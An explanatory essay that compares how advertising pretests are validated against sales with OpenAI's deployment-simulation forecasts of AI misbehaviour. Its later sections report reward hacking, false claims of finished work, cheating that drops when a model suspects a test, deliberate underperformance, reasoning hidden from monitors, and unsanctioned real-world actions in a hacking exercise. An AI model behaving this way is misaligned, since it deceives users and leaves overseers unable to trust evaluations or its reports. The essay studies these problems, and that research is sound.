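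INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports on a live campaign that measured clicks directly rather than predicting them from a questionnaire. Advertisements from an AI system that researchers had optimised for performance and brand fit had a click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.78% for AI images optimised for their looks and 0.65% for a professional designer's work.

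Clicks are a popular measure partly because they are common enough to compare in a fairly small experiment. An experiment needs about 12,000 views of each advertisement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 0.98% and 0.65% at the usual 5% significance level. If 0.1% of people would buy the product anyway and a good advertisement raises this to 0.11%, detecting the difference takes about 1.6 million people in each group. Many advertisers can't afford such an experiment, so they count clicks and assume that sales follow. G&R (formerly Gallup & Robinson) argues that pretest measures are better validated than digital ones. It sells pretests, but it is right that clicks also need validation if the goal is sales.

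By 2026 there was a new argument for waiting until after launch to assess advertisements. NTU's *Why creative quality needs a rethink in the age of GenAI* (2026), a summary of an article in WARC, says that companies now use generative AI to make hundreds or thousands of versions of an advertisement, far too many to pretest in the traditional way. It proposes assessing every advertisement that runs. AI tools would score each advertisement's quality, partly by checking whether it follows established good practice, and companies would then compare the scores with brand awareness, recall, intention to buy and statistical models of sales. Much of the assessment after launch would therefore be another kind of copy test, and its value would depend on how the scores compared with those other measures.

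### Automated scores

AI tools are also replacing people in pretests. A company uploads an advertisement and receives predicted scores within minutes. The sellers are fairly open about what the tools have learned to predict. Ipsos' *AI in Advertising Research* (2024) explains that developers typically train such models on people's responses to past advertisements, and start using them once they predict those responses well enough. Ipsos used 18,000 advertisements. Its product page, *Creative|Spark AI*, says the predictions are based on relationships with the company's survey scores, and describes those scores as "sales validated".

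Kantar's tool, LINK AI, builds on more than 300,000 of Kantar's own survey tests. *Can AI really decode creative effectiveness?* (Southgate and Erdem, August 2026) reports that more than seven in ten video advertisements received comparable ratings from the tool and from a survey. In the same month, System1 launched a tool that screens up to 100 advertisements at a time. System1 trained it on 18 million emotional responses from consumers, according to *System1 Adds AI Ad Screening Tool* (Daily Research News, 2026). The tool sorts advertisements into low, medium and high bands, which System1 says match human tests nine times out of ten (CMOtech UK). It gives no result when its confidence is too low, so if System1 left those advertisements out, the figure covers only the easier ones. System1 recommends a follow-up test on people for advertisements that pass the screening.

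All three tools therefore learned mainly from test responses, not sales. As a rough calculation, suppose a survey score correlates 0.35 with sales effects, an automated score correlates 0.8 with the survey score, and the automated score is related to sales only through what the survey measures. The automated score's correlation with sales is then 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. If the scores and sales effects follow bell curves, the survey picks the better of two random advertisements 61% of the time and the automated score 59%. The automated tool is almost as accurate as the survey at a fraction of the cost, and nearly all of its weakness comes from the survey's weak correlation with sales.

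A model trained on thousands of surveys could even have less random error than a single survey of a few hundred people, because it can average much of that error out. SMU's *Are AI Models Smart Enough Yet to Measure Ad Performance?* (2026) describes a similar result. Researchers trained a model called AdNotator on people's descriptions of what advertisements contained, and it became more accurate than the individual people. But averaging does not remove an error that most of the surveys share. If day-after recall gives emotional commercials unduly low scores, as McEwen argued, a model trained on recall scores will learn to do the same.

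Simulated respondents, language models that answer surveys in the role of consumers, have this problem too. If a company judges them by how closely their answers match people's, the best they can do is reproduce the survey. They may also add their own errors. The SMU researchers found that language models without special training tended to answer yes to most yes/no questions about an advertisement, whatever the right answer was. A model with the same habit would be a poor substitute for a shopper asked about buying soup.

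Training on past advertisements may also favour familiar ones. Screenvoice mentions a Coca-Cola Christmas advertisement, made with AI, that scored highly in pretests. People criticised it sharply on social media once they learned how it had been made. Guy Murphy, a strategy consultant, suggested that the high score might mainly show that AI can reproduce a formula.

Some evidence compares automated scores with sales. Southgate and Erdem describe a client that used sales models to check 8,500 digital advertisements for three brands. The third of the advertisements that LINK AI rated highest produced 37% more additional sales than the lowest third. An earlier version of the article, Kantar's *Can AI really decode creative effectiveness?*, gave a different client's result for 224 advertisements, in which the top third produced 15 times the sales of the bottom third. Kantar's own analysis of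 970 cases implies that advertisements with high scores in its surveys sell about 1.8 times as much as those with low scores, so it is hard to believe that quality alone produced a factor of 15. Differences in spending might explain it. The 37% figure is more plausible and comes from far more advertisements, though from only three brands.

Southgate and Erdem also advise advertisers not to check the tool on a handful of their own advertisements, calling this "invariably a mistake". They are right that ten cases prove little and that surveys have errors too. They think that when the tool and a survey disagree, the truth most likely lies between the two. But sales could fall outside that range, and an advertiser would need many more than ten sales results to find out.

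## Predicted and actual rates of AI misbehaviour after release

An advertiser usually needs an experiment or a statistical model to find out how an advertisement affected sales. An AI developer can check its forecasts more directly, because it has records of users' conversations with the released model. It can predict how often the model will misbehave, then count how often it does after release. OpenAI did this in 2026 for its GPT-5 series, using deployment simulation. In a forum post about the work, Williams and colleagues write that safety evaluations "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards".

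### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave when it replaces GPT-5.2. In the method that Williams and colleagues describe, researchers start with a random sample of messages that users recently sent to GPT-5.2. They keep each message and the conversation before it, and delete GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it. GPT-5.4 then writes its own reply, which the user never sees.

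In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour missing from the researchers' list. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, finalise the instructions for a grading model, and count the replies it flags. If the grader flags 12 of 100,000 replies for harassment, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. In the last step, after release, the researchers run the same grader on GPT-5.4's real replies and compare the actual rate with the forecast.

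Each simulation covers a single reply. Preliminary trials with several replies in a row did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty and include presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates it isn't, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and misreporting what a tool returned.

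The 1.3 million conversations come from ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and they preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they put them on record in advance:

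1. Simulation would forecast rates more accurately than the no-change baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one.
2. Simulation would also beat challenging prompts, the conversations that OpenAI picks because earlier models handled them badly.
3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

### Thirteen cases behind the 92%

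The best-known result covers 13 cases in which the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for challenging prompts. Each case is one category of misbehaviour over one change of model, such as hate from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

Readers could easily miss how few cases there are. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the percentages without the counts, right after mentioning the 20 categories, though challenging prompts exist for only nine of them. The forum post presents the 92% as a result for GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release.

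| Cases | Number | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Rate changed by less | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All cases | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 9 | 7 (78%) | 7 (78%) |

Simulation's advantage is confined to the large changes. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blinded forecasts, the two methods tied.

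Challenging prompts gave wrong predictions for six large changes, three of them in extremism. All four models passed every extremism prompt, and Williams and colleagues counted this as a wrong prediction each time. That is partly fair, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. But extremism is among the rarest categories, at no more than 4.6 per 100,000 real replies, so a handful of replies can decide whether its rate rose or fell. With extremism excluded, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and challenging prompts in seven, and the two cases that account for the difference both involve help with violent crime.

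Counting only large changes has the same drawback as the ARF's use of pairs with a known sales winner, because a developer learns which rates changed a lot only after release. Before release, the developer has only forecasts. The rates that Williams and colleagues published give a rough idea of how far to trust a forecast of a large change. Simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and got the direction right in 10 of them (83%). When it predicted a smaller change, it got the direction right in 10 of 15 cases.

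A large predicted change deserves attention, but the prediction can be wrong. For GPT-5.2, simulation predicted that the rate of help with violent crime would fall by more than half, whereas the actual rate rose by about a quarter.

### The assumption that nothing will change

Simulation did not beat the no-change baseline for GPT-5.4. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average. If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

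The average depends heavily on how the test scores forecasts. Williams and colleagues chose a rule that penalises a forecast according to how surprising it makes the real count. For a rare behaviour with a forecast rate p and a real rate q, the penalty is very nearly

p − q ln p.

Take fabricated facts, the category for things that the model presents as true against its own reasoning. GPT-5.4's real rate was 322.3 per 100,000 replies. Simulation forecast 127.2, and the no-change baseline 267.7. Simulation's extra penalty is therefore

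[127.2 − 267.7 + 322.3 × ln(267.7 / 127.2)] / 100,000 ≈ 0.0010.

That is a small number, but it is the largest difference in any of the 20 categories, because the rule gives most weight to common behaviours. Without the fabricated facts category, simulation would have come out ahead on average, so the overall result is weak evidence about which method is better in general. Simulation's biggest success was in misreporting what tools returned, where it forecast a rate of 198.2 per 100,000. The real rate was 206.8, up from 65.0 for the old model.

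With errors measured as ratios instead, simulation was closer to the actual rate than the no-change baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasise the 8 of 11. But part of this difference comes from how the categories were divided, because a no-change baseline will be badly wrong where rates changed a lot and nearly right where they changed little.

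Simulation's correlation and median error also look less impressive beside the no-change baseline. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. But for GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the baseline, and both have a median error of about 1.5. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that uses the old rates will produce a high correlation. ARSgroup's correlation of 0.72 across product categories had a similar weakness.

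The no-change baseline did well because GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2, but it can never predict a change. A developer that wants early warning may reasonably prefer a method that is no more accurate on average but catches most of the large increases in misbehaviour. How strongly it should prefer such a method depends on how much trouble false alarms cause.

Outside researchers have found a comparable pattern in benchmarks. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 15 ways to predict the situations in which a language model would misbehave or fail more often. One evaluation, for example, measured the academic subjects in which a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The average behaviour of other models correlated at 0.53 with the target model's behaviour. The correlation was only 0.14 for predictions based on testing the model itself on newly generated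 scenarios, and 0.04 for predictions based on asking the model how it would behave.

New scenarios did better than the average of other models in one evaluation, of harmful behaviour by AI agents, scoring 0.56 against 0.30. Blandfort and Pawar predicted test results, not behaviour after release. Still, their results support comparing every forecast with one based only on what similar models have already done, because a score like 0.56 or 0.91 means little without the score of that simpler forecast.

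### Three versions of the forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

Williams and colleagues then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured simulation. One had weakened the forecasts from challenging prompts. In the other, they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change baseline look much worse than it was. They report the results at all three stages.

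| Forecasts | Simulation beat no change | p | Simulation beat challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The final comparison with challenging prompts has a p-value just under the usual 5% limit. Williams and colleagues say nobody should call this result confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the forecasts of 6 March predate the release, and they did not significantly beat either rival. With nine categories, however, the test could easily miss a real advantage.

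The challenging prompts were also a weak baseline, because OpenAI did not design them to estimate rates. To turn them into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating test results to real rates, but they used only three earlier models, which is very few for such a line. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, and the resulting forecast was 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and simulation had forecast 12.0. In five of the nine categories, assuming no change was more accurate than using the challenging prompts.

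### Calculator hacking

Simulation's least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, meaning that the model takes a shortcut that training happened to reward instead of doing the intended work. The arithmetic may be right, but a user who believes the answer comes from a web search may trust it too much.

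Calculator hacking is the best evidence for the method in one respect and the worst in another. Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's release retrospectively and concluded that their automated audit would have revealed the behaviour beforehand. The old model's replies did not contain it, but the audit could still reveal it because GPT-5.1 wrote new replies. Neither the no-change baseline nor a test for known problems could have done so. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and it was GPT-5.1's most frequent misaligned behaviour.

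For GPT-5.4, the figures per million replies were as follows.

| | Calculator hacking per million replies |
|---|---|
| Simulation's forecast | 17 |
| GPT-5.2's real rate, and so the no-change forecast | 110 |
| GPT-5.4's real rate | 352 |

The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the no-change baseline was too low by a factor of about 3. The real rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, reaching about one reply in 2,800, although the forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear. If OpenAI had set a release limit of 200 per million replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed easily in simulation and then exceeded the limit by three-quarters after release.

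Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the forecasts. Simulation also erred more often in the less safe direction, forecasting too low a rate in 12 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content.

The researchers' third hypothesis was better supported, since an audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The threshold of about 0.003% comes from the sample size. At that rate, 700,000 replies would contain about 20 examples on average, with a chance below 1% of fewer than ten. The researchers assume that their audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times. Their one example of the audit detecting something new is calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was so common that detecting it is only weak evidence that the audit would detect ten cases in 700,000.

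### Imperfect replays and changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the released model works, or because users' conversations have changed since the researchers sampled them. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages from its own real conversations. Any gap between that simulation and the real rate must come from the replay or from chance, because both are based on GPT-5.4's conversations. The gap between that simulation and the original forecast shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead.

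The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in GPT-5.4's own conversations, replayed) × (rate in GPT-5.4's own conversations, replayed / real rate).

The imperfect replay accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the change in conversations can therefore explain a factor of 2.5 at most, and the replay must explain a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8. Errors from these two sources can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the replay was good.

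Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and have since corrected this. That would fit calculator hacking, which depends on how the model uses its browser tool. OpenAI calls the finding good news, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what people will ask. That conclusion is fair for releases a few months apart, but a new product could attract different users or requests, which would make old conversations a larger source of error.

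The rate of misbehaviour in the typical category varied more from week to week while a single model was in use in ChatGPT than it changed from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues take this as a reason to replay only the most recent conversations, although the cause is hard to identify because OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks. Some of the rises and falls that simulation appeared to predict may therefore have had more to do with when the rates were measured than with the change of model.

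Replays are hardest for AI agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to forecast. They therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to pick the real session from a pair, one real and one simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have the extra material, the judge was wrong only 11.6% of the time.

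An accurate forecast needs test sessions that are convincing and in which the model misbehaves as often as it does in real use. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic, the rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

### One developer, one grader and part of the traffic

OpenAI built the models, the simulation and the grader, and only OpenAI has the conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat this study. They can apply the method to public conversations, but the results are weaker. ARSgroup and Kantar also validated their own tests, but OpenAI has been more open than they were about its failures. It published its forecasts and outcomes for each category, including the corrections that weakened its case.

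A version of GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies, so the study tests whether simulation can predict the grader's verdicts. If the grader missed half of all harassment in both simulation and real use, a forecast of 30 per 100,000 could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was 60. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. To detect deception, the grader often needs to read the model's reasoning, and it will miss more if future models reveal less in that reasoning.

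The researchers excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that went through OpenAI's coding agent Codex or the interface other companies use to build on its models. The main forecasts therefore cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations and omit most of the work in which an AI agent could delete files or spend money.

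A random sample will usually miss very rare failures, however serious they are. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and continues to rely on red-teaming and other targeted tests for such failures.

### Forecasts in system cards

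OpenAI first published forecasts of this kind when it released GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The update in April lowered the forecast to 36.5, but the study later measured 63.4. The original forecast was therefore closer for harassment, provided that the system card and the study count violations in the same way. OpenAI used the forecasts mainly as a warning, and would have investigated further if they had shown a substantial worsening in one of the most serious categories.

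OpenAI's next forecasts, in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), put harassment at 56 per 100,000, with a warning that the method was experimental and sometimes had significant biases. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation too much to compare GPT-5.5's real rates fairly with those forecasts. It forecast only 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of Sol and GPT-5.5, so nearly all of the fall from 56 must come from a change in measurement.

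Advertisers often kept weak tests because a new one would have made their past scores useless. OpenAI, by contrast, improves its test so quickly that no version builds up a track record, and readers can't assume that the latest version is at least as accurate as the one in the study. OpenAI says it will prioritise being able to compare predicted and actual rates in future system cards.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, it did report how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates from GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. A developer can run this check before releasing the new model. The check would expose a replay as poor as the one behind the calculator hacking forecast, at least if the old model also showed the behaviour. It can't show how conversations will change after the release.

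OpenAI also began to forecast relative changes by comparing simulations of the new and old models. If simulation halves both rates, the comparison is unaffected. OpenAI expected Sol, relative to GPT-5.5, to produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health, 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. These were the changes that seemed significant at the 10% level, without correction for the number of categories. With about 20 categories, chance alone would produce about two such results. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulation of Sol, but it had nearly missed it in GPT-5.4 with the same method, so only a count of Sol's real replies could show that the behaviour had gone.

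OpenAI forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave inside the company by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. With so few flags, sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. The replays were also somewhat less convincing than in the earlier study. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning included mentions of being tested more often than the reasoning in the original sessions. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work inside the company, so it can check whether the rate of serious flags in real use also fell by about half.

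## Whether the test setting resembles real use

Most of deployment simulation's largest errors occurred because OpenAI's replay differed from ChatGPT. Advertising researchers have a similar problem of ecological validity, because people in a theatre or a mall interview room don't watch a commercial as they would at home.

### What test rooms change

Pechmann and Andrews list forced exposure among the main areas of debate about pretests. People in a test room have little choice but to watch, so the test can't measure how well a commercial holds attention. Suppose commercial A persuades 10% of the people who watch it and commercial B persuades 6%, but at home only 30% of the audience watches A while 60% watches B. A would win in the test room, but at home B would persuade 3.6% of the audience and A only 3%.

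Researchers can make the setting more natural by showing the advertisement among other material. ARSgroup places it in a programme with many other advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission shows it with two others, then again by itself before the detailed questions. The anti-drug campaign shows its advertisement alone, twice in a row. This is the least natural of the three arrangements, yet Pechmann and Andrews report that the test had high validity when compared with later tracking surveys. They give no figures, and Pechmann runs similar tests for research. The result may also depend on the choice of outcome, since a tracking survey is more like a pretest than like a teenager's decision about drugs.

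Real campaigns repeat a commercial for weeks, while pretests typically show it once or twice. According to Bergkvist's summary, marketing scholars Percy and Rossiter recommend two showings for a broadcast advertisement that gives information and three for one that appeals to pleasure or self-image. The evidence on whether extra showings matter is mixed. Rosenberg and Blair found in 1994 that a second showing raised recall but left the ARS persuasion score unchanged, and in the ARF project a second showing made some measures more accurate and others less. Neither result shows how well a pretest can represent a whole campaign, in which people also talk to each other about what they have seen.

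Testing an unfinished commercial instead of the finished one seems to affect the results less than one might expect. Bergkvist cites a study by the firm McCollum Spielman in which persuasion scores for rough and finished television commercials correlated above 0.80. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.80 means that two randomly chosen commercials would rank in the same order in both versions about 80% of the time. In a 1975 study, commercials ranked in the same order on persuasion whether rough or finished, but the size of their effects differed. In a 1980 study, viewers found finished commercials more attractive and less irritating than storyboards, but the two did not differ in persuasion.

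A rough version may therefore be good enough for choosing between two commercials, but less suitable for judging whether one passes a fixed cut-off. Percy and Rossiter would use rough versions only for informative advertisements, because an advertisement that sells a mood depends more on how it looks and sounds. Bergkvist found no comparable studies of print advertisements. The studies of commercials also compare one pretest score with another, so they can't show whether finished versions predict sales better than rough ones.

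### The programme around the commercial

PACT recommends that researchers control the material around an advertisement, and ARSgroup accordingly uses the same programme and surrounding advertisements in many tests. The main evidence that the programme matters is indirect. Bergkvist reports that Clancy and Ostlund found on-air scores less consistent and attributed this to the programme, the audience, the time slot and possibly the interviewers. Because several of these changed at once, their study can't isolate the effect of the programme.

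If programmes do alter scores, showing the same programme in every test makes the results more consistent but the setting less like television. Consistency is valuable because random error weakens a test's correlation with any outcome. Researchers measure consistency by running the same test twice and correlating the scores, which gives the test-retest reliability. Pechmann and Andrews report a reliability of 0.93 for the adjusted ARS score. That figure covers commercials for many brands, so reliability may be lower when comparing two commercials for the same brand.

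A more realistic test can predict worse if it is much less reliable. The correlation that a researcher will observe is roughly

correlation without random error in the score × √reliability.

Suppose a realistic on-air test would correlate 0.6 with sales if its scores had no random error, but its reliability is only 0.5. Its observed correlation is then 0.6 × √0.5 ≈ 0.42. A theatre test that would correlate only 0.5 with sales without error, but has a reliability of 0.93, has an observed correlation of 0.5 × √0.93 ≈ 0.48. Under the usual assumption that scores and sales follow bell curves, the theatre test picks the better-selling of two commercials 66% of the time and the on-air test 64%.

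This could help explain why off-air tests beat on-air tests in the ARF project. An advertiser could keep the realism and reduce the error by running the on-air test in several programmes. If the errors were independent, using four programmes would raise the test's reliability in the example to 0.8 and its accuracy to 68%, but the advertiser would have to pay for four tests.

### How easily models recognise tests

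Participants in ARSgroup's advertising pretests think they are judging a television pilot. An AI evaluation is harder to disguise. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate runs of the same model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The model labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations.

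The evaluations included staged alignment scenarios, impossible coding tasks and competition mathematics. The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on production conversations were understandable, because the users were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for two unprompted signs of awareness: metagaming, which is reasoning about the oversight process, and explicit statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation.

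| What they counted | Traditional evaluations | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% (alignment evaluations only) | 0.018% |

On all three measures, the rates in deployment simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

If one in 1,000 of a model's conversations were a test, about 98% of the conversations that the detector labelled as tests would be real. But the detector mistakes at most 1.1% of tests for real use. A model that was equally good at spotting tests, and misbehaved only when a conversation looked real, could pass almost every test and still misbehave in about 95% of production conversations. The detector had an easier job than the model would, though, because it saw the full transcript and was asked whether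 the conversation was a test.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may introduce that idea into its reasoning. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* by examining the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. They recorded the activity that accompanied yes and no answers to questions about being in a test, and used the average difference between the two as a probe. They then measured how far other prompts moved the model's activity in the same direction.

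Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt at random, the probe Nguyen and colleagues chose ranked the test prompt as more test-like about 82% of the time. Ranking by prompt length alone was right 58% of the time. In four sets of deception tests, the probe classed 37% to 100% of the prompts as test-like. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the figure was 37% for one set because its entries were short and resembled real situations. In two of the other sets, scripted dialogues with deceptive actions tended to score as more test-like than honest ones, so the probe may have partly detected deception.

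### Recognising a test and saying so

When asked, GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every alignment evaluation, but it mentioned being tested in at most 26.8% of runs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains why neither figure shows how often the model recognised a test while taking it. The model's answer to a direct question doesn't show whether it had recognised the test during the original task. Counting mentions in its written reasoning, as system cards usually do, misses any recognition it doesn't write down.

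Newer models raise the possibility of a test much more often. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The increase from 26.8% to 96% is not a measured trend, because the scenarios differed from OpenAI's and the 96% includes cases where the model considered the possibility without concluding that it was being evaluated.

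Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter definition and counted only transcripts in which the model's awareness of being tested affected a concrete choice. According to cheema, the rate was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are more useful for tracking a trend because Anthropic reports them on the same scale.

For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic used another measure, the share of transcripts in which the model considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test. That share was about 29%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the rate was higher in some of the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown. An average over all transcripts can therefore understate the problem where evaluators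 most need a reliable result.

Chinese models show similar signs. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a rise in evaluation awareness from near zero within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional, which differs slightly from recognising a safety test.

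The company Reflection had a more reassuring result for its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam mentioned being tested about as often on safety tests as on deployment prompts, except in jailbreak tests. The exception is unsurprising because many jailbreaks are elaborate and artificial. But the comparison includes only what Beam wrote, and Beam could have recognised other tests without saying so.

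Silent recognition may become more common as models do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without showing any working. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest solved by the earlier models AISI tested. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

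### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) checked for this with a honeypot, a task that contains a planted opportunity to cheat. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it, but Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%.

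peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment, and a model that reads an explicit announcement may react differently from one that only suspects a test. Still, the two models show why the share of tests that a model recognises doesn't reveal how misleading the tests are. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 5% of real conversations:

- If it cheats at Fable 5.2's rates, 7% when it suspects a test and 34% when it doesn't, the evaluation will give a rate of about 8%, while the rate in real use will be about 33%.
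- At Fable 5.1's rates, the evaluation will give 53% and the rate in real use will be 57%.

Recognition also distorted the comparison between the models. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the announcement and 7.6 times as often with it. Developers therefore can't assume that two models react equally to a test.

Other results from peralice suggest that honeypots may have made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is. On a benchmark of honeypot tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws, and peralice had the impression that it lied and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. One ordinary task is too little evidence to establish this, but it would be useful for evaluators to repeat the comparison.

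Nguyen and colleagues tried to change Llama's behaviour by altering its internal activity. They instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Shifting its activity along the direction that best separated tests from real use recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a line about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Llama evidently could respond to information about its setting, but that internal direction had little effect on the response. Other interventions on its internal activity were hard to interpret, since one linked to Japanese emoticons recovered more than 20%.

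A model that believes its situation is artificial can also behave worse. In a hacking exercise that AISI ran in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

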